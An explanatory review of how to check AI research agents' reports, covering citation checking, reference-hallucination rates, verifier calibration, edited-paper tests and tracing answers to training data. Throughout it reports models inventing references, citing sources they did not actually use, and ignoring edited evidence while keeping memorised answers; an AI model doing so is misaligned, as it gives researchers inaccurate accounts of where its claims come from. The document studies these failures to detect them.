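Some of this behaviour is defensible. An agent that must choose an option may reasonably do so by elimination. When agents were also given an option for insufficient data, they earned less than half as much credit for the original answer once its evidence was gone. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict established biology. But most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict, and even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, agents followed it only 67% of the time.

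Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Accuracy with the original data hardly changed, while accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%. The agents could analyse the data well enough, but their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have overridden the data.

This supports the main finding of Ríos-García and colleagues without depending on labels or on what an agent writes. It also weakens their conclusion that agents will need different training before their reasoning can justify their results, because a scaffold could hide gene names automatically without changing the model. A biologist can already run an agent on the same data with and without gene names and look closely at any answer that differs. But hiding the names also removes useful background knowledge, as renaming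 a dataset's columns does.

The test has only 18 questions, all from one field, and nobody seems to have repeated the original graph analysis on models from late 2026.

### Whether a check can replace a sound process

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process behind these agents' results can't justify them. Kevin Jablonka, one of the authors, told Science News that scientists usually can't trust a result unless they trust the process that produced it. But a separate check can also justify a result. If a chemist identifies the ion again with a different instrument and gets lead, it no longer matters whether the agent handled the ammonia test sensibly.

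The value of checking an agent's result depends on how independent the check is. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) ranks new data, other methods and physical tests above agreement among similar agents, which may share the same mistake. Rerunning the agent's own code is weaker still. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a system that kept testing hypotheses even though its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks. Rerunning that study would probably produce the same meaningless comparison.

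An agent's research process matters even when a good independent check follows it. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, of which 10 are true, and an experiment confirms 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. It will confirm 9 true claims and 4 or 5 false ones, so about a third of the confirmed claims are false. If a more careful agent makes 100 claims, of which 50 are true, the same experiment will confirm 45 true claims and 2 or 3 false ones, so only about 5% of the confirmed claims are false. The process stops mattering only when the check accepts almost no false claims, as with a proof checker.

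A check may also cover only the conditions in which the agent happened to be right. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a simulated detector. In eight attempts, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when the conditions changed. Repeating the measurement under the original conditions would have confirmed all eight results. A researcher who wants to use such a result at a different energy, or a yield at a different temperature, also has to test it under the new conditions.

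## Checking that a citation exists and supports the claim

Many claims in an agent's report rest on published work rather than on an experiment the agent ran. A reader can check those claims without knowing how the agent worked. The check has five steps.

1. Split the text into single claims and pair each claim with its citation.
2. Resolve the reference, which means finding the publication that it names.
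3. Fetch the publication's text.
4. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
5. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.

In the example of catalysts A and B, if the cited article doesn't exist, the check fails at step 2 and the model invented the reference. If the article exists but reports only A's yield, the check fails at step 5. A failure at step 3 doesn't show whether the article exists or whether it supports the claim, since a paywall or a slow server can block access to a good source.

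A checker should count invented references and unsupported claims separately. If 10 of 100 references are invented and 63 of the other 90 support their claims, the support rate is 70% among real references but 63% overall. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks that test only whether references support their claims overstate reliability in this way.

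Even step 1 involves choices that change the result. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence that had none, so a source can be marked as failing to support sentences it was never meant to cover. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) scored each sentence separately and found that the citation next to an uncited sentence often supported it.

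### Resolving a reference

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for step 2. The program extracts the title, authors, year and identifiers from the reference, then searches several scholarly databases in turn and finally the web. It keeps the candidate with the most similar title. A language model then scores how well the candidate's details match the reference, from 0 to 10. The program labels the reference as invented if the score is below 1.25, as exact if it is 7.25 or higher, and as a real paper with wrong details if it is in between.

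The test of the program started with 982 real physics references. GPT-4o mini altered details in 300 of them and rewrote another 326 as plausible papers that don't exist, while the remaining 356 stayed unchanged. The program labelled 88.9% of the 792 test references correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.2% with web search and worked examples, and GPT-5.4 reached 64.8% without either. The program was best at spotting invented papers (F1 of 0.983) and worst at spotting wrong details (0.817).

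Real references may be harder to check than these artificial ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that CiteAudit, a similar tool, was 97% accurate on generated examples and 90% on real cases.

Models often get details wrong when they cite real papers. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), they get titles right most often and DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign, least often. So a chemist whose DOI link fails should search for the title before concluding that the paper doesn't exist. A working link doesn't prove that the cited paper exists, because a model can give an invented title a real paper's DOI.

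### How often models invent references

Asai and colleagues asked models without retrieval to list the papers behind their answers, then looked up the titles. They report that 78–90% of the papers GPT-4o listed were invented, although their table gives 78.7% for computer science and 94.8% for biomedicine. News reports still repeat the 78–90% range, but it comes from a 2024 model tested without search.

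Later models fabricate fewer citations, though their rates vary a lot. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that commercial models and research agents that can search the web invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because a made-up address can accompany a real paper. Neither study covers the models of late 2026.

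Some invented references end up in published papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Researchers searched for each title in two large databases and accepted small differences, such as up to three changed characters. This matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o mini then removed items that weren't academic papers and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search reduced that number further.

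A reference that remains unmatched after all this may still be real. It might cite an obscure journal, or a title translated from another language. Such cases were just as common before ChatGPT appeared, so Zhao and colleagues treated the unmatched rate in November 2022 as the normal level of error and counted only the excess. For a month t,

invented references = R × ε,

where R is the number of references in that month and ε is the rise in the unmatched rate since November 2022. Suppose the rate was 1.0% then and is 1.4% now. In a month with 500,000 references, 7,000 are unmatched and about 2,000 of those are invented, but the method can't tell which 2,000.

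According to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the estimate of ε compares references to the same journals and conferences over time, so a shift towards citing poorly indexed journals doesn't count as invention. The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Excess unmatched rate | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
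| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, fitting an exponential curve to the monthly counts to project the rest of the year. Nearly two-thirds of August's total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a random 10% of papers and seem to have multiplied the result by ten.

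The estimate assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched rate after November 2022. This assumption is supported by the excess being larger in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more of those signs. The true number could well be higher, since a reference that pairs a real title with the wrong authors counts as matched, and the audit left out the 18.2% of references that had no title.

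Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so a reader can't find them by looking for obviously fake bibliographies. Journals don't reliably remove the invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. They had to estimate this because they knew only the probability that each unmatched reference was invented, which is the excess rate divided by the sum of the excess and normal rates. The estimate covers only preprints that a journal accepted. Editors may have rejected others with worse references, so journals may stop more than 15% of invented references overall.

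Google Scholar may list an invented reference as a separate entry once a paper citing it is online. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted an entry without a paper behind it as real only if at least three other works cited it. A chemist who looks up a title should open the paper itself rather than rely on the search result.

### Finding the passage

A long article may support a claim in a single sentence, so a checker has to read all of it. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) cut each cited text into overlapping windows of 600 characters and accepted the citation if any window supported the claim. They warn that reading only the beginning of the text makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher.

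A cited passage that doesn't support the claim is often still on the right topic. In one example, a model wrote that certain attacks can identify leaks of sensitive information, but the cited passage stated only that word vectors are trained on potentially sensitive data. A program searched the other passages the model had received, found one about such attacks, and changed the citation to that passage.

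BM25, a simple formula based on shared words, ranked the right passage first in 69% of 1,375 test cases, compared with 76% for the best language model and 3% for random choice. But shared words can't show whether a passage supports a claim or contradicts it, since "A gives a higher yield than B" and "B gives a higher yield than A" contain the same words. The program therefore runs its verifier on the new passage before moving a citation to it. In real outputs, most of the claims it flagged had no supporting passage among those provided, so moving the citation could not fix them.

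Finding a replacement in the whole literature is harder. *AttriCite* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed the citation from 299 passages in computer science papers and asked models with a search tool to find the cited paper. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, found it 72.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini 63.7%. A search based on the passage could find each missing paper. The test accepted only the original citation, so some answers marked wrong may have been equally good sources.

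### OpenScholar

OpenScholar, which Asai and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026, is designed to prevent invented references, not just detect them. It answers questions about the literature in five steps.

1. It searches 45 million open-access papers, cut into passages of 250 words, and adds results from a scholarly database and a web search.
2. A second model scores each passage against the question and keeps the best ten (five for questions about a single paper).
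3. A language model writes an answer in which each citation is a number that points to one of these passages.
4. The model writes up to three comments on its draft and revises it, searching again if something is missing.
5. The model checks that statements which need a citation have one, and adds any that are missing.

The third step rules out invented papers, because the model can cite only what the search returned. In the test where GPT-4o invented most of its references, OpenScholar invented none.

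Asai and colleagues measured whether citations support the claims attached to them using citation F1, which combines recall (the share of statements that their citations support) and precision (the share of citations that support their statement and add something to it). On 100 computer science questions, the small version of OpenScholar, with 8 billion parameters, scored 47.9 out of 100. PaperQA2, a rival system, scored 48.0, and GPT-4o without retrieval scored 0.1. GPT-4o's score is partly a result of the test, which compared its claims only with the abstracts of the papers it named. A detail such as a 92% yield may appear only in the main text. OpenScholar's score fell to 28.2 without the second model that selects passages, and to 44.0 without the final check.

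Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with those of other experts, who had spent about an hour on each answer. According to the University of Washington, the scientists preferred the small OpenScholar model's answers to the experts' 51% of the time. The figure was 70% for a version of OpenScholar built on GPT-4o and 32% for GPT-4o alone.

Length might explain part of OpenScholar's advantage over the experts, but it was probably not the main reason. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives average answer lengths of 1,447 and 706 words for the two OpenScholar versions and 424 for the experts. To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words. The scientists still preferred the short answers to the experts' or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full answers.

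The comparison doesn't show that OpenScholar's citations were sound. The scientists spent about five minutes on each pair of answers, too little time to read the sources, and only 9% of the explanations that Asai and colleagues analysed mentioned citations. The version that the scientists preferred had the lower citation F1 on the same 108 questions (37.5 against 42.8), so a literature review can cover more and read better even when its citations support less of it.

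General models with web search have since caught up with OpenScholar on the broader measure of correctness. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* quotes scores on the computer science questions of 57% for OpenScholar, 55% for GPT-5 with web access and 54% for human experts.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents on 130 general research questions, not specifically scientific ones. For each citation, a program tried to open the link, one judge model checked whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and another checked whether it supported the claim's facts. Facts that the page contradicted or didn't mention counted as unsupported, as did uncertain cases.

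| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links from all 11 leading commercial models worked more than 94% of the time, but the linked pages supported only 39–77% of the claims that cited them. The lowest figure among all 14 models was 24%, for an open-weight model. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the claim is right.

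With more searching, citations supported their claims less often in the two models that Onweller and colleagues examined further. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all the links still worked. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources. A chemist could test this by asking for a few narrow comparisons one at a time instead of a single long review.

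The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the fact judge had the same limit, it would have missed any support further down. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the fact judge after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often it was wrong.

### Checking the verifier

Goo and colleagues measured how much the choice of verifier affects the share of citations judged unsupported. They collected cited answers from four open-weight models, each used with OpenScholar's prompts, with PaperQA2's prompts, and with neither, then ran five verifiers on the same answers. The share ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to about 18% with the strictest.

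They also ran the verifiers on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims that experts had compared with passages from papers. In the table, recall is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The last column is calculated from their figures for 300 citations in the models' answers.

| Verifier | Recall | Specificity | Flagged out of 300 |
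|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a small model trained to judge citations | 0.90 | 0.54 | 13 |
| OpenScholar's own citation check | 0.50 | 0.92 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 20 |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for testing retrieval systems | 0.30 | 0.96 | – |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 0.25 | 0.97 | 53 |

DeBERTa-NLI rejects three-quarters of the supported claims. AttrScore accepts nearly half of the unsupported ones, and Asai and colleagues used it to compute OpenScholar's citation F1, so some of the citations counted as supporting a claim probably didn't support it.

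The verifiers also disagreed about which citations to flag. Out of 300 citations, AttrScore flagged 13 and DeBERTa-NLI flagged 53, but they had only 9 in common. Goo and colleagues measure this overlap with negative-specific agreement, which is twice the number of citations both verifiers flagged divided by their total number of flags. It was 18/66, or 0.27, for this pair and 0.30 for the other two pairs. Part of the disagreement arises because DeBERTa-NLI was stricter. Even if it had flagged all 13 of the citations AttrScore flagged, the agreement would have been only 26/66, or 0.39.

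Goo and colleagues attribute most of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict verifiers rejecting sound citations. That is plausible, but we can't estimate from the SciFact figures how many they rejected. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of sound citations on SciFact. If it had done the same on the models' answers, it would have flagged well over half of the 300, not 53. Its recall must be much higher on these answers, so people would have to label a sample of them to find the true rate.

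The verifiers differ much less in how well they rank citations than in recall and specificity. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90 on SciFact, so most of the difference in recall and specificity comes from their thresholds. A laboratory can therefore choose a cheap verifier and set the threshold itself.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Split-conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the verifier catches a chosen share of unsupported citations. The researcher first collects n citations that people have judged to be unsupported, and has the verifier score each for how likely the source is to support the claim. Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores are s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. If the researcher will accept missing a share α of unsupported citations, the rule is to flag every new citation whose score is at or below sₖ, where

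k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The proof is short. Suppose a new unsupported citation arrives, and its score is no more likely to be high or low than the n earlier ones. Among all n + 1 scores, the new one is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The rule catches it if its rank is k or lower, which has a probability of k/(n + 1), and because of the rounding this is at least 1 − α. (Ties can only raise the chance of a catch.)

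With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. The rule flags everything at or below the 90th score and catches a new unsupported citation with probability at least 90/100. With n = 25, k is 24 and the probability is 24/26, or 92%. Goo and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where using the 90th percentile of 25 scores caught only 85%. With fewer than nine examples, k is larger than n, so the researcher would have to flag every citation.

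The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 citations the researcher might have collected. The threshold from any one set usually catches between about 83% and 95%.

The argument assumes that the new unsupported citations resemble the old ones closely enough for their scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new scores together is equally likely. This is the only assumption about the scores, so the guarantee holds even with a poor verifier, although a poor verifier will flag many more sound citations.

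Exchangeability can easily fail when a laboratory moves to a new field. Goo and colleagues calibrated AttrScore on questions about AI papers. For unsupported examples, they used other passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject and scored 0.20 on average. They then applied the thresholds to 71 biomedical claims from SciFact, each paired with a passage that was on the right subject but contradicted the claim. These passages scored 0.50 on average.

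| Target catch rate | Caught among AI papers | Caught among biomedical claims |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 98% | 61% |

The field and the difficulty of the examples both changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference. Goo and colleagues describe the biomedical claims as close to the hardest case and expect real catch rates to lie between the two columns.

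Raising the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83 restored the 90% catch rate on the biomedical claims, but it also flagged many more citations. The lower threshold flagged 3.3% of the citations in answers written with OpenScholar's prompts and 6.1% with PaperQA2's, while the higher one flagged about 46% of citations. If 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and all 50 are as hard to catch as the biomedical ones, the higher threshold catches about 45 but flags 460. Somebody then has to read about 415 sound citations to find those 45, and it may be simpler to read all 1,000.

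Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating for each new use by labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system being checked. But this sample leaves out the unsupported citations that the verifier missed, which have the highest scores of all the unsupported ones, so the new threshold would be too low. A random sample of all the system's citations avoids this but takes much more work. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 99 of them means reading about 2,000, or roughly 165 hours at five minutes each. A laboratory without the time for this can still read the lowest-scoring citations first, but it won't know what share of the unsupported ones it has found.

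## Whether the answer came from the cited source

A cited article can exist and support the claim even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. In the catalyst example, the model may have answered "A" from patterns it learned in training and then cited an article that happened to agree. Researchers call this post-rationalisation. A verifier accepts such a citation because the article supports the claim.

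A model that post-rationalises may still answer "A" when a new article finds that B does better. Post-rationalisation can also make evidence look stronger than it is. A review might list ten articles in favour of A when the model has only repeated the same answer ten times, without drawing it from the articles.

### Editing one fact in a paper

A tester can separate the two cases by changing what the article says. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, mainly with QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. For each suitable question, they changed one fact that settles the answer, updated its other mentions, and left the rest of the paper alone. For example, they might change "4.2 points" to "2.4 points" or "improves" to "degrades". Programs checked that nothing in the edited paper still supported the old answer,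 and people reviewed every pair used for testing.

The same edit to the catalyst article would look like this.

| | Original article | Edited article |
|---|---|---|
| Results table | A 92%, B 78% | A 78%, B 92% |
| Abstract | A outperforms B | B outperforms A |
| Question | Which catalyst gave the higher yield? | Which catalyst gave the higher yield? |
| Supported answer | A | B |

A model that answers "A" for the original article and "B" for the edited one has followed the article. One that answers "A" both times has ignored the edit, a failure that Xu and colleagues call evidence bypass. A model could also answer that there was no difference, which is wrong for the edited article but isn't bypass. The tester has to change every mention of the result, because a model that answers "A" might otherwise have read it in a part left unedited, such as the abstract.

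Xu and colleagues used this test to study distillation, in which a small "student" model (here with 4 billion parameters) learns to imitate a larger "teacher" (here with 30 billion). In the version they tested, the student writes its own answers, the teacher computes its probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The last column of the table covers only questions the model answered correctly from the original paper.

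| Student model | Right on original papers | Right on edited papers | Kept the original answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| After standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| After distillation on paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

A laboratory that compared the first two models on ordinary papers would choose the distilled one, although it is worse at reporting unexpected results. With distillation, the number of questions answered correctly at first and then given the same answer after the edit rose from about 10 to about 19 in every 100. Accuracy also rose on papers whose key passage had only been reworded, so a general difficulty with edited text doesn't explain the increase. When the key passage was missing, the distilled model's output stated that the paper didn't contain the answer 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0%.

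The effect was largest on questions where the student, when tested before distillation without the paper, already strongly preferred the original answer. Distillation raised bypass from 29% to 49% in the quarter of questions with the strongest preference, and from 12% to 17% in the quarter with the weakest. A model can have such a preference without having memorised the paper. Most papers report that a new method improves on the old one, so "improves" is a good guess even without seeing the paper.

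Ordinary training doesn't discourage this kind of guessing. If each question appears with only one paper, a model can learn the answers, ignore the papers, and score as well as a model that reads them. A model that ignores the papers can be right at most half the time if the same question appears with two papers that support different answers.

Xu and colleagues therefore trained the student on such pairs and added a penalty for each paper:

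max(0, m − s(supported answer) + s(other answer)),

where s is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and m is 0.2. Suppose that, given the edited catalyst article, the student scores "B" at −0.5 and "A" at −0.4. The penalty is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3, and it reaches zero only when "B" scores at least 0.2 higher than "A".

Training on the paired papers with the penalty recovered 66% of the accuracy lost on edited papers and kept 85% of the gain on original ones. But the repaired model still did worse on edited papers than the model before distillation. Without the penalty, the same training reduced bypass to 27.2% but left accuracy on edited papers at 38.5%, so the student had often dropped the old answer without finding the new one. Showing the teacher the decisive passage worked much better (52.6% accuracy on edited papers and 14.8% bypass), but it requires someone to mark that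 passage in every training paper.

The results were similar on a second set of papers and with a smaller student, but nobody has repeated this experiment on large models. Much newer agents showed a related weakness in Zhang and Li's tests with reversed gene data. Those agents might have had good reason to distrust the data, but that reason doesn't apply to a question about what a paper reports, because the paper determines the correct answer.

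### Citations on answers from memory

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) checked both the answers and the citations of six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models general-knowledge questions and passages from Wikipedia, then replaced a number in the passages, such as a date, and asked again. A model that still gave the original number must have relied on memory, since the number was no longer in the passages. The share of cases where this happened ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers still had a citation, about the same share as for answers that followed the passages.

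The first version of the test overstated the problem roughly twofold because it changed the passages but not their titles. A model could still read the original year in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" after the text had been changed to say 2029. A chemist who edits an article for such a test should also check its title, captions and reference list.

The result also depends on the size of the edit. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the new date was 2 to 5 years away, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century away. The model gave its original answers before the source was edited, so the size of the edit can't affect where those answers came from. The test therefore measures how readily a model accepts a change in its source. Researchers reading new papers need to know this, but it means no single figure gives the share of answers that come from memory.

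In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave a more useful answer that included both the number in the passage and the number it had learned in training, and noted that the source seemed wrong. A researcher would usually want both numbers.

Asking the question without any documents gives a rough warning that a model may answer from memory instead of the source. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without documents for 220 claims, and it kept that number for 13.2% of them after the passage was edited. For the 205 claims where it couldn't produce the number, it did so 2.9% of the time. But the model followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 claims, so knowing an answer doesn't mean that it will ignore the source. Even the best automatic detectors, which compare the model's probabilities with and without the passages, have the same problem, and fewer than half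 of the answers they flag came from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also report that a standard verifier did no better than chance at detecting answers from memory. They explain that a model picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That is a good explanation for ordinary documents, where the source supports the claim and there is no mismatch to detect, but not for edited passages. On those, the verifier was too weak to detect the contradiction. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the number in the answer, so a simple text search would have caught them all.

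A different test is to try to change the citation without changing the answer. In one example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a passage about an old Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the Batman passage, although the Ledger article was still there. Adding words from the answer changed the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set of web pages.

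Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the new passage, since the planted words are in it. Even so, a few matching words were sometimes enough to make the model cite that passage instead of a much better source. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for right answers were no more resistant, which makes sense because the rewards didn't depend on the citations.

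### How Llama-3.1-8B decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the parts that produce a citation. They asked simple factual questions, each once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." After writing "Kampala", the model can open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Let d be the model's raw score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. The researchers used activation patching, copying internal values from one run into the other, and scored each patch by the share of the difference in d that it restored. If d is 3 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2), or 60%.

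The decision seems to develop in three stages.

1. **Early layers.** The model adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document and carries it to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet copying the values at this one word could switch the citation on or off. The values seem to record that the document and the question name the same thing.
2. **Middle layers (10 to 20).** Many attention heads contribute. Disrupting head 8 in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any single component usually recovered only 10% to 30%. The model apparently needs several signals together before it cites.
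3. **Late layers.** A few components, including head 13 in layer 24, raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop.

Internal values at the answer ("Kampala") were not among the strongest influences on the citation. van Dort and Heuss suggest that whether the model cites may be determined by a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. This would explain why copied words can move a citation without changing the answer. But they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. The irrelevant documents also seem to have been about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A document such as "Uganda exports coffee" would be a better test, because it has the right name but not the answer.

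The researchers could also change whether the model cited a document by scaling the outputs of some of its components. When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. However, increasing the outputs doesn't make the model use the document, and it slightly increased the number of citations to irrelevant documents across the full set of questions.

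The method did poorly on questions that need several documents. The unaltered model cited exactly the right documents for 0.1% of 6,808 such questions, and the altered model did so for 2.4%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since the scoring missed citations written in other forms, such as "from Document 1". These results come from only one small model, so researchers can't yet use internal values to tell whether a particular citation is faithful.

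### Tracing an answer to the training data

If an answer came from memory, the training data may show where the model learned it. Anyone can search that data if the developer has published it, as the Allen Institute for AI has for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an OLMo model in about 4.5 seconds.

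1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those that are least likely to match by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the prompt and the response.

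A match shows only that the model could have learned the text from the document. In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem using the step 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, and the tool found the same line in the training data. The match would look the same whether the model recalled the line or worked it out. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it. If the model repeats a false yield from an unreliable web page, that page will still match the response.

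Finding no match is also weak evidence, because a model can reword what it has learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code broke long matches into short, common ones, so the true source no longer ranked first.

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if the model had trained without a particular document. Retraining the model once for every document would cost far too much, so researchers use an approximation:

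influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Here z is a training document and q is the answer. The gradient g shows how changing each of the model's parameters would change its error on z or on q. H describes how these gradients change as the parameters change. Influence is high when learning from z also makes the model better at producing q.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked these estimates by retraining small models. For each fact they studied, such as that Paris is the capital of France, they removed the Wikipedia sentences that named both Paris and France. If one of the names was fairly uncommon, they also removed the sentences that contained only that name. They then trained a second model on what remained and focused on 261 facts that the first model had learned and the second had not, for which the removed sentences clearly mattered. Yet at most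 26% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence contained both names. With one of the methods, 66% contained only one.

Those rankings aren't necessarily wrong, because a model may learn something about France's capital from sentences that mention only Paris. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts that the full data covered reasonably well. Of the roughly 660 facts the first model had learned, the second still got about 400 right, perhaps by combining other sentences or guessing well. So even when the training data includes a sentence that states a fact, the model may not need it to answer correctly.

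Searching for matching words and estimating which training documents influenced an answer can rank different documents highest. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that an ordinary word search was better at finding documents that state a fact than its best influence method, even for a model with 8 billion parameters. Word search is therefore more useful to a chemist checking a remembered yield, while influence estimates are more useful to a developer deciding which data to change.

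*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim et al., 2026) connects the training data to a model's hidden states and answers. The researchers sorted OLMo 2's answers by whether the material had appeared in training and whether the answer was right. The largest version was right on 80% to 83% of multiple-choice questions about material it had seen, and on about 44% of questions about later events. The second figure is low partly because the researchers kept only those questions that all the models had failed when asked without options.

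Asking a model to check its own answers may help researchers least with new results. When the model judged whether its answers were right, its judgements were correct 80% to 84% of the time on material it had seen, but only about 54% of the time on later events, where guessing would give 50%.

Ye and colleagues also argue that models hold rare facts that they fail to express. On questions about things named only once in the training data, the smallest model chose the right option 54% of the time, while a probe of its hidden states scored 84%. But the probe had to separate right answers from wrong ones, which it could do by detecting uncertainty even if the hidden states didn't contain the fact.

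Another approach is to train the model to name its own sources. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on many practice questions that linked facts to the titles of its training documents. On questions about scientific papers, 32.6% of the model's citations named the right paper, compared with 2.4% after simpler training. Even a correct citation shows only that the model has linked the fact to the paper, since it may have learned the fact elsewhere.

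For most leading models, nobody outside the company can search the training data. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model's apparent discovery is new reasoning or somebody else's work without credit, and asks developers to publish searchable data and full transcripts. If a model proved a famous open problem such as the Riemann Hypothesis, there would be little doubt that the proof was new, because specialists would have known about an earlier one. It is much harder to be sure that a reaction mechanism didn't come from an obscure thesis, so a chemist should search the literature before describing a model's suggestion as new.

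## Reports whose claims can be traced and re-run

To check a finished report, a reader usually has to reconstruct where each claim came from. If the agent's scaffold records an evidence chain for each claim while the agent works, the reader can look up the source instead. A good chain also lets the reader repeat the calculation behind the claim.

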